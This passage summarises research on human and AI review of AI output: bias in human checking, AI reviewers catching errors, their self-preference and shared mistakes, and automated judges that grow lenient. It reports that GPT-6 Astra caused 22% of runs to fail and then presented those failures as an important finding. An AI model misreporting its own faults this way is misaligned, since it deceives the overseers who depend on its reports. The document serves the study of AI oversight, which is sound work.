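People rely less on a machine's answer when they have to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A reviewer of NELL's cities could have seen the word "denial" without a label and chosen its category, instead of confirming or rejecting "city". This takes longer because the reviewer does the task from scratch, but it is most useful for the random sample that developers use to measure accuracy, where a biased label does the most damage.

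Explanations are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they can make people rely more on wrong answers, but reduce that reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact sentence or table cell behind a conclusion makes checking easy, while a fluent argument may only make the conclusion more convincing. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error halves the share of drafts released with an error, from 0.85% to 0.42%. A more accurate system would not have that effect until it was good enough to go unchecked.

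Showing reviewers the source helps them catch only the errors that the source reveals. In the greenhouse gas experiment, the original table was on the screen throughout. Most people noticed when a figure came from the wrong cell, but most didn't notice when the right cell held the wrong kind of figure.

### Replacing some checks with AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read everything a system produces, so they could save people much of the work of finding and judging errors. They are already useful for this in some technical work. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI program looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers checked the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 randomly chosen papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The program also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes and did best on formulas.

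AI can also reduce the number of candidate solutions that people have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects wrong solutions to difficult problems while discarding very few correct ones. On average, 46% fewer wrong solutions reached people with this system than when AI reviewers voted.

AI reviewers are worse at catching omissions than other errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 planted errors, and every system had trouble with omissions. The test did not count false alarms, so it cannot show how much time people would have spent on them.

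Judgements of quality are harder still. Baig and colleagues asked language models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, the model agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

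Language models also favour text they generated themselves, according to a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). A learner that reviewed its own conclusions with the same preference would tend to approve its errors. Models can also overlook their own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In an experiment from an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too little room to respond, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

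An AI reviewer can become too lenient as the systems it reviews improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge of freelance work, such as architectural drawings and animations. The developers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of projects by older models, as human judges had. It then accepted 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

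The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could track relative progress. Its absolute scores were wrong partly because inspecting the work required the same skills that the AI workers lacked. For example, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and a judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. An AI critic that sent work back for revision did improve the results, so a reviewer can help find faults even if nobody should trust its approval.

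If the reviewer shares the learner's errors, repeating the review cannot remove them. For example, a reviewer trained on NELL's list of baked goods would have approved "persistent cookies" as a baked good every time. Suppose a learner has made 1,000 errors and the reviewer shares half of them. If the reviewer catches 60% of the remaining errors it can recognize on each pass, it finds 300 on the first pass and 120 on the second, but never more than 500 in total.

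Using a different model to review helps somewhat. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that one language model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

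Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so more accurate AI reviewers may not be more independent.

AI reviewers can also trust a system too much. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short business briefs against company filings. It let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the drafts' true error rate. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

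People need to check some of what an AI reviewer approves as well as what it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates both approaches for a US food assistance programme, assuming that people correct 80% of the real errors they receive. If the AI flags only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach their target for payment errors when people review only the flagged cases, and 25 do when people also carry out ordinary reviews of the rest. With perfect flagging, the numbers are 21 and 27. If people correct only 60% of the real errors they receive and the AI flags 80%, the numbers are 17 and 24.
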